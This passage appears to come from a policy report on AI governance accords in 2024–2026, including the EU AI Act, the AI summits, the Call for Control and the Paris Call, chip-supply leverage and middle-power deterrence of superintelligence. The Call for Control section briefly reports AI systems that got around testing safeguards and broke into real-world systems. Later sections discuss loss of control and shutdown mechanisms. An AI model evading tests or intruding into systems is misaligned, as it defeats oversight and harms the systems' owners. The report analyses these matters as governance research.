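4. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

None of these layers limits how capable a model may become. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

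The accord's wording is also weak. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a negotiator from CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, contrasts it with CFIUS's agreements with companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The White House Accord only says that the signers "believe each company should implement" the four layers, and nobody can show that a company has violated a statement of belief. The accord uses the word "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly about standards.

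That criticism is slightly too harsh. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) ends with "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But the accord is voluntary, and it doesn't name a common auditor or a method of testing. It also leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which are among the largest owners of AI compute. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

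Companies can also withdraw their pledges at will, even within a day, whereas Canada had to wait a year for its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol to take effect. Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

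Competition makes such retreats likely even when a company's leaders are worried. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR researchers working at Anthropic at the time found it was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company may sincerely want everyone to slow down but see no point in doing so alone.

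The laboratories' calls for regulation make state limits somewhat more likely, because governments find it easier to regulate companies that ask for it. Unlike DuPont, AI developers have no obvious substitute to sell. The leading developers might gain from a cap that froze their advantage over smaller rivals, which would give those rivals a reason to oppose it.

METR's work at Anthropic is a useful test of outside evaluation done at a company's invitation. Anthropic gave METR's researchers unusual access but kept the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's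 judgment. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, but Anthropic decides whether it has crossed that threshold and controls most of the evidence.

Pledges can still prepare the way for state duties. They give auditors practice, and the White House Accord acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its steps into law. Even a developer sees limits to what companies can do alone. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists things that only the US government has, including classified intelligence and the ability to coordinate with other countries. Coordination matters most for an international limit, because China's government cannot hold the United States to a promise made by six American companies.

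### What makes frontier AI easier to limit

Frontier AI is easier to control in one important way than many of the things earlier agreements limited, because so few organisations can produce it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests international rules could focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. By contrast, the authorities behind the Paris memorandum have to oversee thousands of ships, and the FATF's rules apply to banks in almost every country.

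The chips come from even fewer suppliers. TSMC prints their circuits on silicon using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies them with data quickly, and three companies make nearly all of it. Belfield notes that many steps in this supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. By this measure, AI chips are easier to control than the equipment for making nuclear weapons. Countries in the chain may be able to use their position to influence the frontier states.

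This concentration should last for some time. Barnett points out that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. A country also can't build a chip industry as quickly as a company can copy a model.

Data centres are also hard to hide. Belfield projected in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 400 times the estimate for Grok 4, might be possible by 2030. It would use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. A facility of that size needs power lines and cooling equipment that are visible from space, but inspectors would need other ways to find out what the chips inside are computing.

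These advantages depend on frontier training continuing to need enormous amounts of compute in one place. Belfield acknowledges that big algorithmic improvements or better distributed training would undermine his proposals. The spread of chips is also a problem. Most are still in a few large data centres, but Barnett warns that the number in smaller countries is growing quickly, and that a hidden stockpile could be dangerous even with only a small share of the world's chips.

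He also expects tracking new chips as they leave the factory to be much easier than finding those already sold. This is a good argument for an early, modest agreement. A register of chip sales would not limit anyone's training, but a later cap might depend on it, and governments would struggle to reconstruct the records afterwards.

### Coalition or non-proliferation?

Proposals for AI treaties often take nuclear non-proliferation as their model. *The Coalition* (2025), an essay by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a defensive military coalition is a better comparison. MIRI is a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

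Non-proliferation aims to keep a dangerous technology from spreading beyond those who already have it. An AI treaty modelled on the NPT might let the United States and China continue while denying advanced chips to others. MIRI's proposed agreement would stop everyone, including those two countries, from building superintelligence. Its members would give up something none of them has yet, because they all regard it as a threat to themselves.

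The essay's main historical evidence is that bitter rivals have joined forces against a greater danger. Britain and the Soviet Union fought Germany together, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. States in such coalitions can accept enormous costs. The Second World War took more than 40% of annual American output at its peak, and MIRI expects a halt to AI development to cost far less. The comparison also helps explain how frontier states could accept a cap. If each believed that its own superintelligence would be as dangerous to it as a rival's, it would no longer see stopping as giving up an advantage.

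MIRI admits that critics could say the threat isn't clear, external or defeatable. The first objection is the most serious. Churchill welcomed Stalin as an ally after German troops had invaded the Soviet Union, and nobody in either government doubted the invasion. But experts still disagree about whether superintelligence would be uncontrollable, and Trump describes AI mainly as a contest to win. Coalitions also tend to break up when the danger seems to pass, whereas a halt might have to last for decades. A member of an AI coalition might also be tempted to continue AI development in secret, whereas members of a wartime coalition had no reason to build the enemy's army for themselves.

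Regional accords matter less under the coalition model than under the non-proliferation model. Countries without frontier developers can strengthen non-proliferation just by promising not to build the technology, as most members of the nuclear-weapon-free zones did. Such a promise does little against a danger that comes from the frontier states themselves. An early accord would help a coalition mainly because chip records, trained inspectors and agreed definitions would already exist if those states became frightened enough to stop.

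## Have the regional and coalition accords on AI tightened so far?

A few of the accords have tightened, but none limits how far a company may develop frontier AI. The EU AI Act has tightened the most. It started as a draft law about particular uses of AI. Lawmakers added duties for the developers of the largest models before it passed, and since August 2026 the EU has been able to fine developers who breach them. The other accords have mostly gained members or topics without becoming much stricter.

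### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. It covers companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based, and its strictest rules for developers apply to models "with systemic risk". These are general-purpose models at or near the frontier, whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this group.

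A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model reaches the threshold, or once it knows the model will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. Above the threshold, a developer has four further duties:

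1. It tests the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.
2. It assesses the systemic risks and reduces them.
3. It records serious incidents and reports them to the Commission's AI Office.
4. It protects the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and tampering.

The Act does not cap development. A company can fulfil all four duties with a model of any size, and the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. A developer that trained a model with a hundred times Grok 4's compute and kept it for its own research would probably have very few obligations under the Act.

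The closest thing to a limit is in a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

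The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months (they can extend this by another three). This is about as quick as an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol. However, the Commission can raise the threshold as well as lower it, and the pressure so far is probably towards raising it. Developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by the middle of 2025. A higher threshold would spare smaller developers, but it would also exempt models that better algorithms have made as capable as an older frontier model.

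Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

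Legislators fixed all of these dates when they passed the Act, so the apparent tightening from one step to the next can't show that the earlier steps persuaded anyone. The later steps do show that a timetable written into law can hold even when the political mood changes, at least for the frontier rules.

The EU delayed other parts of the Act. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect in late July 2026, days before the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to begin. It moved those duties to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, though many companies had also lobbied for a delay. The Omnibus tightened the Act in one place by banning, from December 2026, AI systems that produce sexual images of children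 or of people who haven't consented. It did not change the main duties on frontier developers.

The Omnibus matters for any staged accord that relies on dates set in advance, because a majority that can tighten a rule quickly can also postpone it. Downs and colleagues assumed that members could make a strict rule hard to loosen, but the EU's ordinary lawmaking offers little protection against loosening.

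There are also signs that the Act reduces interest in stricter measures. On 9 October 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). This is weak evidence, because a commissioner has obvious reasons to defend her own law, and because less than three weeks earlier the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had signed a statement asking states to explore a new international institution.

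The EU can extend its rules to more countries more easily than most accords can. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt most single-market laws through the European Economic Area, and countries that want to join the EU have to adopt its laws. None of these countries has a frontier developer, so they add little to the AI Act's control over frontier AI.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. Countries outside Europe can also join. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in early 2025.

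Signing the convention does not bind a country. It takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and it still lacked them at the end of 2025. This minimum participation clause is much weaker than the Montreal Protocol's because five small countries could satisfy it.

Parties to the convention must make sure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks and keep records that let people challenge decisions. Each party must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. None of these duties concerns the size or capability of a model. The convention leaves out national defence, lets parties exempt national security, and mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet in use.

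The main dispute in the negotiations was over private companies. Under the compromise, each government can either apply the convention's rules to companies or address the risks of private AI by "other appropriate measures". That flexibility probably helped the United States to sign, but it also means that the United States, the only frontier state to do so, could ratify the convention without accepting any specific duty for its AI companies. Gilligan's model suggests that letting reluctant countries do less can leave committed ones free to do more, but this convention sets no stricter tier for any country.

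### Southeast Asia and Africa

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and added a supplement on generative AI a year later. Both are voluntary. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* lists the lack of binding enforcement first among the region's gaps. It also notes that members differ widely in government readiness to use AI, with Singapore ranked second in the world, Laos 137th and Myanmar 143rd. A single strict rule for all of them would be hard to design. The Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* describes how each country goes its own way as a result, with some drawbacks.

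Some people expect a change. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* (2026) argues that rivalry between the superpowers has stalled global AI rules, while regional blocs like ASEAN are moving fast enough to establish rules that countries will follow. Trade agreements are the obvious way to do this, because a country that breaks one can lose access to its neighbours' markets, whereas ignoring a voluntary ethics guide carries no such penalty.

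The best available test of this idea is ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), which members signed in Manila on 14 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, it is the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy and takes effect 180 days after signing, which works out to mid-May 2027. It covers digital trade, payments, data flows, cybersecurity and AI. Countries that are ready can start on a project and others can join later, much as the Treaty of Tlatelolco let willing states begin without the rest.

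But the binding parts have little to do with frontier AI. Allan Gepty, a Philippine trade official, said in September that AI agreements among ASEAN members typically fall under economic and technical cooperation, such as training workers. In SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026), he adds that members must negotiate the specific programmes once DEFA takes effect. So the agreement has legal force, but its section on AI mostly commits members to further talks.

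One of DEFA's binding topics could get in the way of stricter rules. The agreement covers the protection of source code, according to UA.News' *ASEAN signs first digital economy agreement*. Source code clauses in other trade agreements typically stop a government from demanding a company's code as a condition of selling in its market, usually with an exception for regulators conducting an investigation. If ASEAN members later wanted routine inspections of large models, they would need to check that such a clause allowed them.

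DEFA was also slow. Negotiations began in September 2023 and took 38 months. Even at the slower estimate of one doubling every seven months, AI time horizons would have grown more than fortyfold in that time.

ASEAN's next steps point towards wider use of AI rather than tighter limits on it. Singapore takes the chair in 2027, and in June its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, named wider adoption by small businesses, workers and governments as a priority (The Straits Times' *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). This makes sense for countries with no companies building frontier models, since they have little to gain from a domestic cap.

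China's official press seems comfortable with regional rules if they are mild. Global Times' *What can China-US cooperation contribute*, a commentary in a state-run newspaper, welcomes the Lowy Institute's argument as a "third path" but warns that excessively strict regional rules could become market barriers. This suggests how Beijing might respond to a regional cap, though one commentary is not a government's position.

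Regional accords could also grow by linking to one another. EIAS's *From Connectivity to Compliance* argues that the EU AI Act can serve as a global baseline and that trade talks between the EU and ASEAN are a chance to spread it. Southeast Asian governments may find that baseline less attractive now that the EU has postponed many of its own rules.

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its members' ministers endorsed in July 2024, is softer still. It runs until 2030 and encourages the 55 member states to write national strategies, train people, build data centres and guard against harms such as bias and disinformation. It has no inspectors or penalties. Africa has very little of the world's compute, so its governments mainly want more of it. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African countries backed plans for a $60 billion AI fund. The strategy neither rules out later limits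 on frontier AI nor prepares for them.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

Most later statements refer back to the AI summits, although the summits are neither regional nor a fixed coalition. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, which recognises that frontier AI might cause serious or even catastrophic harm but contains no obligations. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), the most substantial results of the British and American push on frontier risk were voluntary company commitments and new national AI safety institutes.

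The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to define thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. As written, this is the strictest commitment in any of the accords, because it covers development as well as deployment. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them.

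Separately, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. Shared thresholds would have tightened the accords, because companies could no longer have chosen thresholds that suited them.

The governments did not keep that promise. At the Paris summit in February 2025, discussions of risk, the summits' original subject, "were not so much deprioritised as excised", according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British security institute RUSI. Sessions on company safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city. On 11 February, 58 countries signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). That was twice as many signatories as at Bletchley, and they included China but not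 the United States or Britain.

The companies did somewhat better, with most of the leading developers publishing safety frameworks in time for Paris or soon afterwards. The frameworks differ in what they measure and the limits they set, and Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause, so even the companies' voluntary commitments from Seoul have loosened in places. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, governments talked mostly about access to AI and its economic benefits, and again did not set the thresholds. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

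Governments at Seoul did make one useful agreement, to connect their AI safety institutes, and a network of the institutes began work that November. It survived the change of mood, though it dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The shared technical work may matter more than the summit declarations, just as Europe's air pollution monitoring network mattered more for later agreements than the first flat limit.

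### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September 2026 a group of governments returned to the subject that the summits had dropped. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland led the effort. The official text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. It makes three demands:

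1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

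The third demand revives the thresholds from Seoul and gives them a purpose, to trigger a meeting. Nobody has yet said where the thresholds would be set. A meeting is much weaker than a cap, but a cap would need an institution very like this one.

The reported number of signatories has grown. The Finnish list of 21 September has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave a count of 21 countries and the Commission. Nine more countries had joined by 28 October, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*, which would bring the total to 30 countries.

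The first list included Canada and every Nordic country except Sweden, but also Australia, Germany, Spain, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore, Kenya and South Africa belong to regional bodies that have adopted nothing comparable. Joining a coalition let them take a position on frontier AI without waiting for their neighbours to agree.

The countries with the most AI had not signed the Call as of 22 September. Stanciuc notes the absence of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. The Call is therefore mostly a request from countries without frontier developers to companies and governments elsewhere, and it does not bind even its signatories.

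The founders did look for a next step. In late October Støre and Stubb hosted a virtual meeting on how to take the Call forward. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, who took part, reported that the leaders had discussed practical ways to cooperate on AI safety, including incident reporting. Countries would share lessons from failures and near misses, as already happens in aviation. He suggested that interested countries start with a pilot to "build confidence before moving towards a wider framework". Such a pilot would be a small staged accord, starting with willing countries and a light obligation and producing something that later members could use.

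### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, mostly by video, on 9 November 2026. The meeting produced the three-part Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text.

In the first part, the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse for cyberattacks or for making biological or other weapons, and loss of control over the AI. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The second part makes developers responsible for disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and for building in ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. The third part covers warnings. Signatories will share information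 about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers a confidential channel.

The lists of signatories changed within a day here too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), from 9 November, lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway). It also lists ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four people from civil society, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies. The three added governments had all taken part in the meeting, so they may simply have needed longer to approve the text.

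The wording of the Paris Call differs between copies. In the French presidency's version (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026), the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Dutch copy matches it, but the Canadian one leaves out verification, perhaps because it follows an earlier draft. The signatories never say who would verify what, so including the word currently changes little.

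The promise about shutting models down goes beyond the EU AI Act in one respect, because it covers models that a company is still training or uses only internally. Several other promises depend on rules that exist elsewhere. Signatories commit to strict compliance with standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, those authorities would mainly be American. The US government has not signed, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting. Its own arrangement with the developers, the White House Accord, is voluntary.

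BetaKit points out that Google, Meta and China's government are also missing, and that nobody has explained how the commitments would be enforced. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. The French AI safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacks a means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

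CeSIA's criticism seems fair. At least six of the ten companies on the first list had already signed the EU's code of practice, which makes similar demands in more detail and lets companies show that they comply with a law. For these companies and the EU governments that signed, the Paris Call adds mostly publicity, shared formats for evaluation results and a link to countries outside the EU.

### Did the Paris Call grow from the Call for Control?

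The Paris Call built in part on the Call for Control, which it lists among the efforts that laid the groundwork for it. Of the six governments on its first list, all but France had been on the Finnish list in September. The Call for Control had also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and incident reporting became one of the Paris Call's three parts.

But the Paris text gives the same credit to the Seoul commitments, the G7's earlier work and a meeting of the UN Security Council. France had also been pursuing its own diplomatic effort since June, when Macron hosted the G7 at Évian. SecurityWeek reports that he urged the rich democracies there to work together on regulating advanced AI, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an international forum to draw up guardrails. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes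 the November meeting as a continuation of the contacts made at Évian.

France's change of position is more striking than the overlap in signatories. In 2023 France tried to weaken the EU AI Act's rules for powerful models and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, almost sank the Act. The summit it hosted in early 2025 had little about risk on its programme. By November 2026 France was asking companies to guard against loss of control. Macron had already shifted by June, so the Call for Control can't explain most of the change. The more likely causes are the AI break-ins of 2026 and an American decision in June to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, which reminded other governments how dependent they were.

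So the two statements probably share a cause. Without the Call for Control, Macron would probably still have held his meeting, perhaps with fewer governments and less attention to incident reporting. The nuclear-weapon-free zones and the later global ban on nuclear weapons may also share a cause.

The Paris Call is also not clearly stricter. It gained the companies, and lost some of what governments had asked of them.

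| Subject | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | Mandatory | Developers support independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Serious incidents | Governments share reports | Governments and companies share information and align their categories |
| Shutting models down | Nothing specific | Developers build in the means, including during training |
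| Evaluation results | Trusted evaluation for all regions | Non-sensitive findings in a public repository |
| International body | UN members explore an institution that can enable verification | Signatories explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
| Capability thresholds | Crossing one brings states together | None |

Here the number of governments fell from about 30 to between six and nine, and the demand for mandatory testing disappeared, even though a small founding group is supposed to be able to agree on stricter rules than a large one. One explanation is that the companies were now parties to the text and had to accept every line. The phrase "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" in the section on evaluations looks like the result. A government that wants strict rules may do better to consult companies than to let them co-sign, although their signatures make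 it easier to embarrass them later.

The European Commission signed the Call for Control, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the Paris meeting had no official EU representative. This absence is odd because, among these accords, only the EU's rules are binding on frontier developers. Combining those rules with the coalition's wider membership would be the most natural way to build on both.

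Outside groups had wanted more by this point. The Red Lines appeal called on governments to agree on clear, verifiable limits for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. In October, about 400 scientists asked for an international body to oversee how developers contain models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of security incidents. The Paris Call moves slightly towards such a register but contains no red line.

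Two chances to go further come in 2027, at the Geneva summit and during Britain's presidency of the G20. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to use the presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, which no regional or coalition accord on frontier risk has yet brought in. The American-led Pax Silica group, described in Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), is another coalition, but its declaration is about securing supplies for AI development.

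The table covers changes up to early December 2026.

| Accord | Members | Legal force | Effect on frontier development | Steps towards stricter or looser rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 27 EU countries | Binding, with fines | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security above 10^25 FLOP; no cap | Stricter: duties in 2025, enforcement in 2026. Looser: Omnibus delays high-risk duties |
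| Council of Europe convention | Open worldwide; signatories include the US, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU | Binding on countries that ratify, once five have done so | Almost none; mostly excludes research and development | Wider: more signatories since 2024. Rules unchanged |
| ASEAN guide and DEFA | ASEAN members | Guide voluntary; DEFA binding from May 2027 | None; DEFA's AI provisions are about cooperation | Stricter on digital trade; AI programmes still to come |
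| African Union strategy | 55 African countries | Voluntary | None; aims for more AI capacity | None so far |
| AI summits | 28 countries in 2023; 58 in February 2025 | Voluntary | Companies promised in Seoul to stop at thresholds they set themselves | Stricter in 2024; looser from 2025, with no shared thresholds |
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the Commission on 21 September 2026; about 30 countries by 28 October | Voluntary | None yet; asks for mandatory testing and an institution | Wider within weeks; Singapore has suggested an incident-reporting pilot |
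| Paris Call | 6 governments and 10 companies on 9 November 2026; 9 and 9 on the Dutch list a day later | Voluntary | Developers promise evaluations and means of shutting models down | Stricter than the Call for Control on shutdown; looser on testing and institutions |

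## Can countries without frontier developers constrain those that have them?

Countries without frontier developers can probably get foreign AI companies to accept safety tests and incident reporting in return for access to their markets. Forcing the United States or China to accept a cap would be much harder. The most valuable things these countries could withhold are the machines and memory needed for advanced chips. But withholding them would hurt the United States more than China, and the United States could put pressure on each country separately. In 2026, most of the pressure came from the US government.

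### What these countries hold

The replacement times in the table are rough estimates, based mainly on how long factories and data centres take to build.

| Source of leverage | Main holders | Effect of withholding it | Time a frontier state needs to replace it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markets for AI services | EU, India, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Brazil | Developers lose sales | No replacement, though developers may manage without |
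| Chip-making machines | Netherlands, with Germany and Japan | Chip factories can't expand, and later run short of parts | A decade or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Most production of AI chips stops within months | Several years |
| Chip fabrication | Taiwan | Most production of AI chips stops within months | Several years |
| Sites and power for data centres | Malaysia, United Arab Emirates, Canada, Norway | Small for the United States, larger for China | One to three years |
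| Researchers | Britain, Canada, France, India | Research slows somewhat | Months, if people emigrate |
| Joint deterrence | France and Britain above all | Depends on whether the frontier state believes the threat | – |

Among countries without frontier developers, those in the chip supply chain have the most power to constrain countries that have them. Leaving Taiwan aside, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* counts the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as the essential countries in that chain. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines with mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, made roughly four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025. An embargo on this memory would work fastest, because nobody can finish a leading AI chip without the memory.

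The United States could retaliate against an embargo. ASML builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection. An embargo would also take more from the United States than from China, because the Netherlands has never let ASML ship any of those advanced machines to China. American officials would probably see the embargo as help for their main rival. The Netherlands and Japan could reduce the imbalance by also refusing to sell China the older machines it still buys.

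Foreign sites for data centres matter more to China than to the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute at home. Chinese companies rent a lot of theirs abroad. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented compute abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Even so, if China's compute doubled every year, losing a quarter of it would set the country back only about five months, and losing a third about seven.

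Hosting AI researchers gives a country little leverage because they can move. Google DeepMind is based in London, for example, but its owner could offer the staff jobs in California. That leverage also shrinks as AI systems do a growing share of the research.

Joint deterrence means threatening to stop a project by force. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reviews the argument that great powers will attack a rival's data centres or power supply, with cyberattacks or missiles, before they let it build superintelligence. European governments probably could not make that threat credibly against the United States, which guarantees their defence. Barnett notes that leaders might be unwilling to use force even under an agreed regime, although those worried enough to restrain their own developers might also be worried enough to enforce the limit on others.

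### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes using most of this leverage at once. It considers a country that can neither compete in a race to superintelligence nor stop the race alone. Such a country might ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its independence, which the authors call the "Vassal's Wager". They think this is a bad bet because the superpower may lose control of its AI or no longer need its allies. They argue that middle powers should instead band together to deter everyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence.

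Under the proposal, the agreement takes effect once its signatories represent at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. This minimum participation clause lets governments commit publicly without provoking a superpower while the group is still weak.

The population condition is harder to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have about 30% of world GDP but only about 9% of the world's people. The EU and India alone could barely meet both conditions, with roughly 21% of GDP and 23% of population. Without India, the group would need several large countries such as Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil. By late September 2026, India had not signed even the voluntary Call for Control.

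Once the agreement is in force, members put pressure on outsiders in several ways:

1. They restrict exports of AI-related hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
2. They impose penalties that grow as an outsider's research becomes more dangerous, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
3. They treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which in extreme cases would let members claim a right of self-defence.

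The agreement specifies in advance which research triggers which penalty, and all members act together. Outsiders then know where the limits are, and any retaliation by a superpower falls on the whole group. An outsider can end the pressure by accepting a verification framework, such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The penalty agreement thus adds a way to recruit countries to a cap that others have designed.

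The paper predicts that membership will spread much as in Baldwin's domino theory. Eventually one superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last holdout would face isolation from the rest of the world.

This works only if members believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction or give one country permanent dominance, because otherwise the sacrifice makes little sense. Trade must also matter more to a superpower than winning the race to superintelligence, which the paper admits will be true only for a while. It warns that a government that thinks superintelligence is within reach may accept huge temporary losses for total victory, so even complete isolation could fail. The agreement also has to start early, but governments may not take the danger seriously enough to join until late.

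In an online discussion, a critic argued that American or Chinese leaders would accept enormous economic losses if they thought superintelligence was two to five years away. One of the proposal's authors agreed and said this was why it included self-defence. He said he would be surprised if the coalition formed so quickly that it never had to use any of its penalties. He thought that in the worse cases, economic measures might at least slow the superpowers while members prepared military deterrence.

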